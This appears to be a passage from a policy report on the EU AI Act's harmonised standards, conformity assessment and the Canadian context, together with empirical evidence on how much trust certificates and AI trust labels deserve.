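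The Statutory Instruments Act requires the regulator to ensure that a document incorporated into a regulation is accessible, and nobody can be penalized for breaking a rule in a document that was not accessible to them. The document doesn't have to be free. In 2018 a divided Federal Court of Appeal ruled that CSA keeps its copyright in the Canadian Electrical Code even though provinces have made the code law. The EU's highest court has been more sympathetic to public access.

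CNSC tries to give interested parties free access to the standards in its regulations, including CSA's. Free access would be a sensible minimum for AI standards too. A rejected applicant who distrusts the Montréal tool should not have to buy a standard to find out how the supplier was supposed to test it. For a hiring standard, the government should also start with a fixed reference, so that a minister has to read and defend each new edition before it affects job applicants.

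## How standards carry legal weight under the EU AI Act

The Montréal company can sell its CV-screening tool in Canada without showing a regulator any test results. If it first sells the tool to a department store in Lyon in 2028, it will need a file of evidence that the tool meets the European Union's AI Act, which French authorities can ask to see. Canada has no general statute of this kind. European standards on AI are still voluntary, but a company that follows the relevant ones has much less to prove.

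### From a legal requirement to a standard

The Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are intended for use in eight listed areas, including hiring, education, policing and access to essential services such as credit. Others are regulated products, such as diagnostic software, or safety components of such products. The "provider", usually the company that developed the system, must manage its risks, train and test it on suitable data, and design it so that people can oversee it. The system must also keep logs and be accurate and secure. Articles 8 to 15 state these requirements in fairly general terms. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure.

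Since 1985, the EU has written product law by putting the essential requirements in the statute and leaving the technical detail to standards. For AI, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of European countries, to write the standards. The two organizations had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.

The Commission first sends a request listing the legal requirements the standards should cover. JTC 21 drafts the standards, and CEN and CENELEC publish them. The Commission then checks each published standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal of the EU. Only this citation gives the standard legal effect. Under Article 40, authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

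The European Commission describes this presumption of conformity as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities. Suppose a cited standard called for providers of hiring software to test it on at least 2,000 past applications and report the results by age group. If a provider had done so, a French regulator challenging the tool would have to show that it broke the law anyway. A provider could use its own method instead, but would have to justify it. Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act, so a provider can see which requirements the presumption covers.

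The European Commission plans to have its own staff, mainly from its AI Office, review an AI standard before citing it. It listed some of the criteria in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, specify reproducible tests and avoid interpreting the law. About a dozen officials tried these criteria on all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together. Even after the Commission cites a standard, an EU state or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

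Article 41 lets the Commission adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications. It can do so when no cited standard exists or is expected soon, and the standards bodies have refused a request, missed its deadline, departed from its terms or dealt poorly with fundamental rights. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as cited standards, but they are harder to depart from, because a provider that does so must show that its own solution is at least as good. CEN and CENELEC have missed two deadlines, but the Commission said in February 2026 that it was not planning common specifications. It preferred to fill gaps with guidance and would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

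### Who checks the system before sale

Under Article 43, the kind of assessment depends on the kind of system.

| High-risk AI system | Assessment before sale | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric system, where the provider has fully applied cited standards or common specifications | Provider chooses between internal control and a notified body | Optional |
| Biometric system in other cases | Review of the quality management system and technical documentation | Required |
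| System in the other seven areas, including hiring | Internal control | None |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | The product's usual procedure, with the AI requirements added | Depends on the product law |

"Internal control" is self-assessment, and no one outside the company has to approve the result. The provider confirms that its quality management system meets the Act, checks the system's technical documentation against the legal requirements, and confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. Lawmakers chose self-assessment partly because few certifiers had experience with AI, and they allowed the Commission to extend outside assessment to the other seven areas later.

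Under the rule for biometrics, a company selling remote face recognition can avoid outside assessment only by applying cited standards or common specifications in full. While these are missing, it has to pay for a notified body. Delays in the standards therefore create more work for notified bodies, which are also behind schedule.

Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, clarifies that adding high-risk AI to the product does not remove that option. The amendment also takes machinery out of the ordinary AI Act procedure. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

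After a successful assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, which can be digital for software. The marking is the provider's own statement that the product meets EU law. If a notified body took part, its four-digit number appears beside the marking, so a buyer can tell whether anyone outside the company assessed the system. A notified body's involvement doesn't guarantee that the product complies, as the PIP breast implant scandal showed.

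A reliable figure for how many notified bodies EU states have designated for AI is hard to find. NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies, is the place to check. The total may well be small, because lawmakers said one reason for amending the Act was that states had been slow to set up their assessment arrangements.

A conformity assessment body applies to its national authority, which assesses it and notifies the Commission and the other member states. They then have a short period to object. The amendment introduces codes for what each body may assess, covering regulated products, biometric systems and particular AI technologies. A body that knows X-ray machines would need to show that it also understands the type of AI inside them. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, examine how the choice of procedure changes what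 the Act requires of these bodies.

A body that already works under certain product laws can save time by making a single application where those laws provide for one. Under certain conditions, it may also assess AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026, until late January 2028. The AI rules for products take effect about six months later. A medical device assessor can use the 18 months to gain experience with early applicants, but it will need its AI designation by the time assessment becomes compulsory.

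### Three years of requests and one cited standard

In May 2023, the Commission first requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The first deadline was April 2025. The Commission revised the request in June 2025 and set a new deadline of August, which CEN and CENELEC also missed, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

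CEN and CENELEC then took unusual steps. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that their technical board paused unrelated new work in JTC 21 on 30 September 2025. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, leads JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness. Two weeks later the boards agreed to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed JTC 21's standards to skip the final vote if the public enquiry went well. In an enquiry, the national bodies vote on a draft, and anyone can send comments through them.

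According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, when a draft skips the final vote, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. A disability group could therefore point out a real gap in a draft and still see the standard published without a fix. CEN-CENELEC defends this by saying that work on the next version starts immediately, and the Commission can still refuse to cite a bad text. Skipping the vote seems acceptable for a standard on logging, where mistakes are fairly easy to correct, but much harder to accept for one on bias, because companies will build their tests around the first version.

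The first harmonised standard under the Act was EN 18286, on quality management for providers of AI systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 gave it legal effect on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. The Commission can cite a standard with restrictions, so a provider should read the decision before relying on the whole standard.

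The new standard, EN 18286, covers only one of the ten areas, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says it "changes everything". Its legal effect is also less clear than it looks. Article 40, as lawmakers adopted it in 2024, ties the presumption for high-risk systems to Articles 8 to 15, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. The European Commission's revised request also describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. In practice, the Commission and CEN-CENELEC treat EN 18286 as a way to show compliance with Article 17, and regulators will probably do the same. A company that expects a dispute should still check how the October decision describes the standard's legal effect.

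The other standards are further behind. Three drafts went to public enquiry in May 2026:

- prEN 18228 on risk management, which CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) sets out;
- prEN 18282 on cybersecurity, in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026);
- prEN 18229-1 on logging, the first part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

As of October, EN 18286 was the only standard for the AI Act that CEN and CENELEC had finished. They had aimed to make the delayed standards available by the end of 2026.

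General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are even further from having standards. The Act gives their providers separate duties, but by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any standards for those duties. It points providers to a voluntary code of practice instead. Following the code can help a provider show that it complies, but doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

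### Why lawmakers chose fixed dates

The rules for the eight listed areas were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. Because almost no standards were ready, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to make the start dates depend on when standards became available. The rules for the listed areas would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that enough standards or other support existed, and no later than 2 December 2027. Those for products would have applied twelve months after that confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028.

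The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, removed the trigger and made those latest dates the actual ones. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. In the amendment's preamble, they attribute the delay to missing standards and late national authorities. They also mention legal certainty and the need to avoid further delays.

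Legal certainty is a good reason for fixed dates. Under the Commission's plan, duties would have begun only after the Commission declared the standards sufficient, or at a latest date, so a supplier signing a three-year contract in early 2027 could not have known when its duties would start. Providers would also have complained if the Commission had approved a thin set of standards. Worse, the plan gave companies on the drafting committee a reason to work slowly, because each month of delay in the standards could have postponed their duties by a month, up to the latest date. With fixed dates, slow drafting hurts those companies, since they will have to comply without the presumption of conformity if the standards are late.

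The standards may still be missing when the rules start to apply. EN 18286 took 94 days from adoption to legal effect. If the others take as long, CEN and CENELEC must finish them by the end of August 2027 for the Commission to cite them by 2 December. They would have to finish by the end of February 2027 to give providers the six months that the Commission originally thought necessary. That looks very tight for drafts that only went to enquiry in May 2026, so a provider would be unwise to wait for them.

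### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate isn't enough

Although European standards bodies often adopt international standards unchanged, the Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 against Article 17 of the AI Act and rejected it, mainly because the two define "risk" differently and give the management system a different purpose. A company therefore cannot rely on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to show that it meets Article 17.

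ISO's management system standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which in practice means its effect on the organisation's own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, and focuses on harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A hiring tool that ranks older applicants too low might therefore be a small risk to the company that sells it but a serious one under the Act.

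This contrast is slightly overstated, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an impact assessment. The standard lets the company set its own risk criteria, and under the Act the provider still makes the first judgement about which remaining risks are acceptable. The main difference is that under the Act a regulator can reject the provider's criteria and overrule its judgement.

A company can leave a product out of the scope of its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but a provider's quality management system under Article 17 has to cover every high-risk system it sells. The quality management system must include a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for testing before, during and after development, and arrangements for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The 2026 amendment lets all small and medium-sized companies meet this duty in a simplified way, which only the very smallest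 could do before.

A certified company still has a head start because it already has internal audits, management reviews and someone in charge of the paperwork, but the certificate doesn't replace the missing parts.

A provider that moves to EN 18286 may not need to buy another certificate. The presumption of conformity comes from meeting the standard, and in a self-assessment the provider decides whether it has done so. The Act doesn't require an independent audit for hiring software, but one would help convince a sceptical customer or regulator.

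### The Montréal tool in Lyon

The Act also applies to providers and users outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. If the Lyon store's Canadian parent ran the tool on a server in Toronto and sent a shortlist to France, the Act would still apply.

Employment is one of the eight listed areas, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes, and its entry includes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow, low-risk tasks, but never those that profile people, and ranking candidates by their CVs is almost certainly profiling. The tool is high-risk in the EU even if a recruiter makes the final choice, although the company might try to rely on the recruiter's role under Québec's rule on fully automated decisions.

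The assessment route is internal control, so it doesn't matter that Canadian bodies cannot act as notified bodies for AI. The company would have to:

1. set up a quality management system, for which it could follow EN 18286;
2. identify the risks to applicants and reduce them, for example by removing features that stand in for age;
3. test the tool and write up its data, design, accuracy and limits;
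4. build in logs and a way for recruiters to question or override a ranking;
5. appoint a representative in the EU, sign the declaration of conformity, add the CE marking and register the tool in an EU database.

EN 18286 would help mainly with the first step. No standard has been cited yet for the other steps, so the company would have to justify its own methods. It could use the draft standards, but following a draft creates no presumption of conformity.

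The bias test may also require the company to have data on applicants' ethnicity or health, which EU privacy law protects strictly. The amended Act lets a provider use such data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be sufficient. The provider must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias. These conditions make it difficult to pool applicants' data from many employers, so each employer might have to calculate its own totals and send the company only those.

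The Lyon store has duties too. It must assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works, and tell candidates and its workers' representatives that it is using the tool. A rejected candidate can ask for an explanation of the part the tool played.

A provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company, the limit is whichever is lower. If the Montréal company has a turnover of €10 million, it could be fined at most €300,000.

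The company could avoid most of this for a while by selling early. If it lawfully puts the tool on the EU market before 2 December 2027, even with a single sale, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. A company that replaces the underlying model every few months will therefore soon lose the exemption. Transitional rules like this are common in product law, but here they give a company a reason to leave an old and possibly biased model unchanged.

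### Value judgements in technical documents

Critics say the EU system hands political decisions to private committees. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote in her opening letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the standards bodies must make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. A committee on electrical plugs also makes choices about safety, but people mostly agree on what makes a plug dangerous and agree much less on when a hiring tool is unfair.

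Under the Commission's criteria, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, but it should not interpret the law. To meet the first criterion, a bias standard would have to specify which groups to compare and how large a gap matters, and it is hard to see how it could do that without interpreting equality law. The November draft on bias largely avoids this conflict by referring to the provider's own specification, which leaves those choices to the company.

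The Commission replies that it controls the result because it writes the request, attends the meetings and decides whether to cite the standard. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. But it acknowledges that it cannot interfere with the technical content once a standard fits the law, and that content is often where the value judgements are made. Regulators can also rebut the presumption of conformity, but the provider holds most of the evidence they would need.

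The critics are partly right. A standards committee can decide the format of a log file with little harm, but elected institutions should decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable in an AI system's results. Common specifications offer a way to do this. One legal ground for using them is that standards don't adequately address fundamental rights, so the Commission should prepare some for bias now.

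### How much weight industry has

Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, argues that large technology companies dominate JTC 21. The Commission cites a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. The Commission also argues that drafting needs industry's technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards.

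The survey is weaker evidence than it sounds. The Commission has no official statistics on the experts' employers, and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. Headcount also does not measure influence, since a company can pay someone to attend every meeting. The complaint is hard to prove because the committee's member list gives only the national body that appointed each expert.

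The drafting process shows some signs of balance. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, chairs the working group on quality management and risk management. ANEC, the European consumer body, has experts in every working group and worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU pays ANEC about €1.37 million a year and ETUC about €366,000 for standards work on all subjects. That is more than SCC's mirror committees offer most volunteers, but it is a small amount for a large AI company. The small drafting group of October 2025 could undo some of this balance because it consists of experts who were already active, and whose employers are likely to pay for their time.

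Naming the experts' employers would settle much of the argument. In its answer to the campaign group, the European Commission (2025) said that privacy and copyright prevent member lists and minutes from being shared widely, and that interested people can apply to join through their national standards body. Privacy is a weak reason for hiding which company pays someone to help write rules with legal effect, and joining a committee is a lot to ask of a journalist who only wants to read the minutes.

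### Paying to read the law

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have changed the status of harmonised standards. The first, *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), arose after a youth centre in Dublin cracked because the crushed rock under its floors contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder sued the rock's supplier, and the dispute depended partly on a European standard. In 2016 the Court ruled that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal has cited it, even though a private body wrote it, so the Court could interpret such standards. It also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind the Irish court in deciding whether the supplier had broken its contract.

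The legal weight of harmonised standards made charging for them harder to defend. In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on testing coated items for the release of nickel. The Commission refused, citing copyright and the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because people need to be able to read the law that governs them.

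The judgment did not require CEN and CENELEC to give their standards away. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for EN 18286, lists the full text for sale. But the Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law. It has now cited EN 18286, so a rejected applicant in Lyon should be able to request a copy from the Commission. Canadians have no equivalent judgment to rely on if they want to read a CSA standard that has become law.

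Standards bodies reply that sales help pay for their work, and that free texts would leave them more dependent on governments or on the companies that send experts. The lost income would be a real cost, but the EU could cover it with grants, which it already gives to CEN and CENELEC for the AI standards. That would be better than charging people to read rules with legal effect.

Access to drafts and minutes is still in dispute. The Commission argues that they are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had ruled only on finished standards and had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. On 27 November, she asked the Commission to make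 the drafting more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She cannot force the Commission to comply. The Commission could start with the bias standard, by asking CEN and CENELEC to publish who drafted it and how they dealt with each objection before it decides whether to cite the text.

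## Judging how much trust a certificate deserves

A bank or department store considering buying the Montréal company's CV-screening tool will probably see a certificate before any test results. How much it should rely on that certificate depends on whether certification makes companies and products safer, and whether certificates lead people to trust the right things. Researchers have studied both questions, mostly outside AI, and a certificate can have one of these effects without the other.

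### Canadians' low trust in AI

Canada ranked 42nd out of 47 countries on trust in AI in a survey that the University of Melbourne ran with KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025. The survey covered more than 48,000 people, including 1,025 in Canada, according to KPMG's *Canada lagging global peers in AI trust and literacy* (2025). Of the Canadians surveyed, 34 per cent were willing to trust AI, compared with 46 per cent of people worldwide.

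A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the gap is probably real. But the survey was online, according to Strategy's *AI skepticism is strong in Canada, survey shows*, and people who answer online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than those who don't. The rank also makes Canada look more unusual than it is. The full survey report, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), puts trust at 57 per cent in emerging economies and 39 per cent in advanced ones. Canada is only five points below the average for advanced economies and ranks 25th among the 30 of them.

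Three quarters of Canadians wanted AI regulation, and 83 per cent said they would be more willing to trust AI systems if certain assurances were in place. These included a human who could override the system, accountability when something goes wrong, monitoring for accuracy, proper standards and assurance from a third party. Because the figure combines all of these, it does not show how many people would be more willing to trust AI because of a certificate alone.

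In its AI strategy, ISED calls low literacy and low trust "the binding constraints" on adoption. KPMG, which helped fund the survey and sells AI services, also argues that people who know more about AI will trust it more. That may be true, but people who already like AI are also more likely to take a course on it. Coutinho and Potts object that the strategy puts literacy and adoption ahead of regulation, although the survey shows strong demand for rules.

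Low trust can be justified, and too much trust also causes harm. Two in three employees in the global survey said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. A good certificate would make people trust reliable systems more and unreliable ones less, so average trust might not rise.

### What certification did for workplace injuries

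The best evidence that certifying a management system can make people safer comes from American workplaces. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examines OHSAS 18001, a workplace health and safety management standard that was the basis for today's ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, OHSAS 18001 sets requirements for procedures, not results. The study combines certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. It included roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI, which certifies companies to such standards.

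Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than similar ones, so a simple comparison would have misled the researchers. To separate this selection effect from the effect of certification, they matched each certified workplace with uncertified ones that had been about equally likely to seek a certificate, then compared how much each group changed over time.

Suppose injuries fall from 50 to 36 a year at the certified workplaces and from 50 to 45 at the matched ones. Injuries at the certified workplaces have fallen by 28 per cent, but part of that drop would have happened anyway. The effect of certification is only the drop from 45 to 36, or 20 per cent. The researchers actually estimated a 20 per cent reduction in all injuries and illnesses, and a 24 per cent reduction in those that led to a job transfer or restricted work.

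BSI calls this conclusive proof, which is too strong. The method assumes that without certification both groups would have changed by the same amount. If a new manager applied for the certificate and also replaced the most dangerous machines, the estimated effect of certification would include the effect of replacing the machines. Results from six Iranian companies are less encouraging. Injuries were no lower in the years when the companies held an OHSAS 18001 certificate, though six companies are too few for a firm conclusion.

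The American result is more encouraging for buyers than for governments. A buyer who wants a safe supplier benefits from both the selection effect and the improvement, and doesn't need to know which is larger. A government that made the certificate compulsory would lose the selection effect, because careless companies would have to get certified too.

### Changing who pays the auditor

Companies normally choose and pay their own certifiers. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed how badly that arrangement can work. The state requires highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the regulator for two years to test a different system at 473 plants.

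The researchers picked about half of the plants at random, randomly assigned each one an auditor, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000. The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

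Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The colleges measured the same plants and found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with about a fifth of the colleges'. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of doing one properly, so some auditors probably made up their readings.

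Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. The plants also cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Plants were assigned to the new system at random, so the kind of plant can't explain the difference. Better auditors can't explain it either, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one.

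Duflo and colleagues tested all the changes as one package, so it is unclear whether central payment would have worked without the repeat visits. Some false reporting continued. The plants had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the study. Honest audits might change less at a company that no regulator is watching.

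Gujarat's old system already had rules against bad auditing. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could be struck off for false reports. This gives reason to doubt that similar rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 will keep AI auditors honest. SCC supervises its certifiers more closely than Gujarat's regulator did, but it mainly reads their files and watches audits that everyone knows it is attending, and it does not routinely send someone back to repeat the work.

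### When the worst applicants want the certificate most

Another weakness of voluntary certification is that the companies with the most to hide may be the keenest to look trustworthy. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found this pattern with TRUSTe, then the best-known privacy seal for websites. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that used software to sign up to websites with single-use email addresses and install their programs on test computers. These tests showed which sites led to large amounts of junk mail or to spyware.

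Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4 per cent) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5 per cent of about 528,000 popular sites without the seal. The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the test.

Edelman measured the selection effect and any effect of certification together, because he could not see how the same sites would have behaved without the seal. His finding therefore does not show that the seal made any site worse. The combined figure is still the useful one for a visitor deciding whether to trust a site.

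TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. It had withdrawn two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one had to make changes first. A better objection is that TRUSTe certified privacy practices, and a site could follow its rules while sending hundreds of emails a week. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that ordinary users take such a seal as a general sign of good conduct. His doubts about TRUSTe's checks are supported by its 2014 settlement of a US Federal Trade Commission complaint that it had skipped more than 1,000 yearly rechecks.

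Only 3 of the 287 sites with BBBOnLine's stricter privacy seal were untrustworthy. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because about seven would have been untrustworthy if the sites had been average, and luck could explain a gap that small. The scheme was also slow, attracted few sites and eventually closed to new applicants.

TRUSTe's seal also seems to have become less reliable over time. None of the 28 sites that held it in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of holders in January 2006. Edelman judged the earlier members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate. Reputable companies gave the seal its good name, and less reputable ones then used it. The early holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates included large, well-organised companies such as AWS and KPMG, and a buyer in 2030 should not assume that later holders are as careful.

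### How weak applicants dilute a certificate

Some invented numbers show how a certificate can lose value even if the auditors work as well as before. Suppose an audit passes 95 per cent of sound applicants and 40 per cent of unsound ones. If a share s of the applicants are sound, the share of certificate holders that are sound is:

0.95s / (0.95s + 0.40(1 − s))

Suppose 1,000 companies apply for a certificate and 700 of them are sound. The auditors pass 665 of the sound companies and 120 of the 300 unsound ones, so about 85 per cent of certificate holders are sound. If a large customer then starts asking for the certificate, weak companies may rush to apply, leaving only 500 sound companies among the next 1,000 applicants. The auditors pass 475 sound companies and 200 unsound ones, and the share of certificate holders that are sound falls to about 70 per cent.

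| Sound applicants | Sound companies that pass | Unsound companies that pass | Holders that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 40% | 85% |
| 50% | 95% | 40% | 70% |
| 50% | 100% | 40% | 71% |
| 50% | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 99.75% (two attempts) | 64% (two attempts) | 61% |

Catching more of the unsound companies would help the buyer a great deal and make the certificate more reliable than it was before the rush, while never failing a sound company would barely help. In the last row, every refused company tries a second certifier with the same chance of passing as before, and nearly two thirds of the unsound companies end up with a certificate.

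A certifier's pass rate alone is a poor measure of how strict it is. In the example, the pass rate drops from 78.5 to 67.5 per cent because the applicants got worse, though the auditors are no stricter. TRUSTe's 12 per cent failure rate is therefore a weak defence. Edelman points out that a buyer learns nothing from a certificate if the audit passes sound and unsound companies equally often.

Refusals would be very informative. In the second case, the auditors refuse 325 companies, 300 of which (92 per cent) are unsound. But a buyer usually can't tell a refused company from one that never applied.

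### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, passed its audits by deceiving the auditors, whereas the unsound company in the example passes because its auditors overlook something. EU law required a notified body to assess PIP, and in 1997 the company hired a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland.

TÜV assessed PIP's quality management system and the design file for its implants. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, but never examined the company's business records or ordered tests on the implants. The design file specified an approved medical silicone, but PIP filled many of the implants with a cheaper industrial silicone and hid the evidence before the auditors arrived.

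The purchasing records would have been a good place to look, because a company that makes implants from an approved gel has to buy enough of it to make them. Similarly, a sawmill can't sell more certified wood than it buys.

In March 2010, after reports of ruptured implants, French inspectors found the unapproved silicone and the authorities took them off the market. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants. PIP went out of business, and in 2013 a French court sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud. Since PIP could not compensate the women, many of them sued the certifier.

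The courts disagreed about how much TÜV should have done. In *Schmitt* (C-219/15), a German patient's claim for €40,000, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The Court left the conditions for damages to national law, and Germany's highest civil court then dismissed the claim. In another case in 2020, the same German court accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. The Paris Court of Appeal held in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

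TÜV's eight visits illustrate the risk of audits that a company can prepare for, although one scandal can't show how often certification fails. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples. For AI, an unannounced check every five years would be far too rare, because a supplier can swap one model for another in minutes and has no physical materials to hide.

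### Whom labels persuade

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether AI labels have any effect on consumers. In three experiments, *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple "trustworthy AI" label raised people's trust in a system and their intention to use it. Adding the principles behind the label raised both further. The 128 volunteers in one of the experiments were not typical consumers, since they were recruited through social media and direct messages and had an average age of 28.

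Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, found almost the opposite when they asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an automated financial adviser. Some were told that a reliable agency had certified the adviser as unbiased, and others that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would consider their preferences. Neither assurance had much effect on trust. Participants reacted much more strongly when they later heard whether the investment had succeeded, although a single investment can succeed by luck and is poor evidence of a good adviser.

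The difference may come from the scenarios or from how much people trust the issuer. In the interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), responsible authorities and people's own experience of using AI systems seemed to raise trust the most. In the KPMG survey, 79 per cent of Canadians had at least moderate confidence in universities and research institutions to develop and use AI in the public interest, compared with 51 per cent for commercial organisations. Canadians might therefore trust a mark more if a university helped to run it, even if its audits were no better.

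People can tell a strong mark from a weak one when the label displays the difference. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, showed 102 people a smart fridge and a voice assistant with labels for low, medium or high data protection. Trust rose with each level. Participants trusted products without a label about as much as those with a medium one, although they knew nothing about how well the unlabelled products protected data.

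Text labels also produced more trust than graphical ones for the same levels of protection, while graphical labels made people willing to pay more. Designers of marks should be careful, because presentation alone can change how much people trust a product. The participants did not have to notice that a certifier was lax, which is a harder task that real buyers face. The TRUSTe and BBBOnLine seals both looked official, and a visitor would have needed Edelman's data to see any difference in quality.

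People also infer more from labels than the labels state. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), users treated a label saying that AI had made an image as a clue to whether the accompanying claim was true. But how an image was made doesn't determine whether the claim is true. A buyer who sees "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" and concludes that a chatbot gives accurate answers is making a similar mistake.

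Even a label that changes people's opinions may not change what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and a chatbot that flattered its users. A warning about the flattery slightly reduced trust in the chatbot, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed people. The largest effect was 0.18 standard deviations, which means that a person who saw no label would be more trusting than a person who saw that warning only about 55 per cent of the time.

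Labels can hurt products that don't carry them. Participants in a study by de Almeida and colleagues trusted unlabelled systems less after seeing a labelled one, which supports the law firm BCF's worry about a two-tier market. A label may also harm its holder if the system later fails. In an experiment that OwnYourAI summarises, unreliable AI lost more trust if it was certified, because people had expected more of it.

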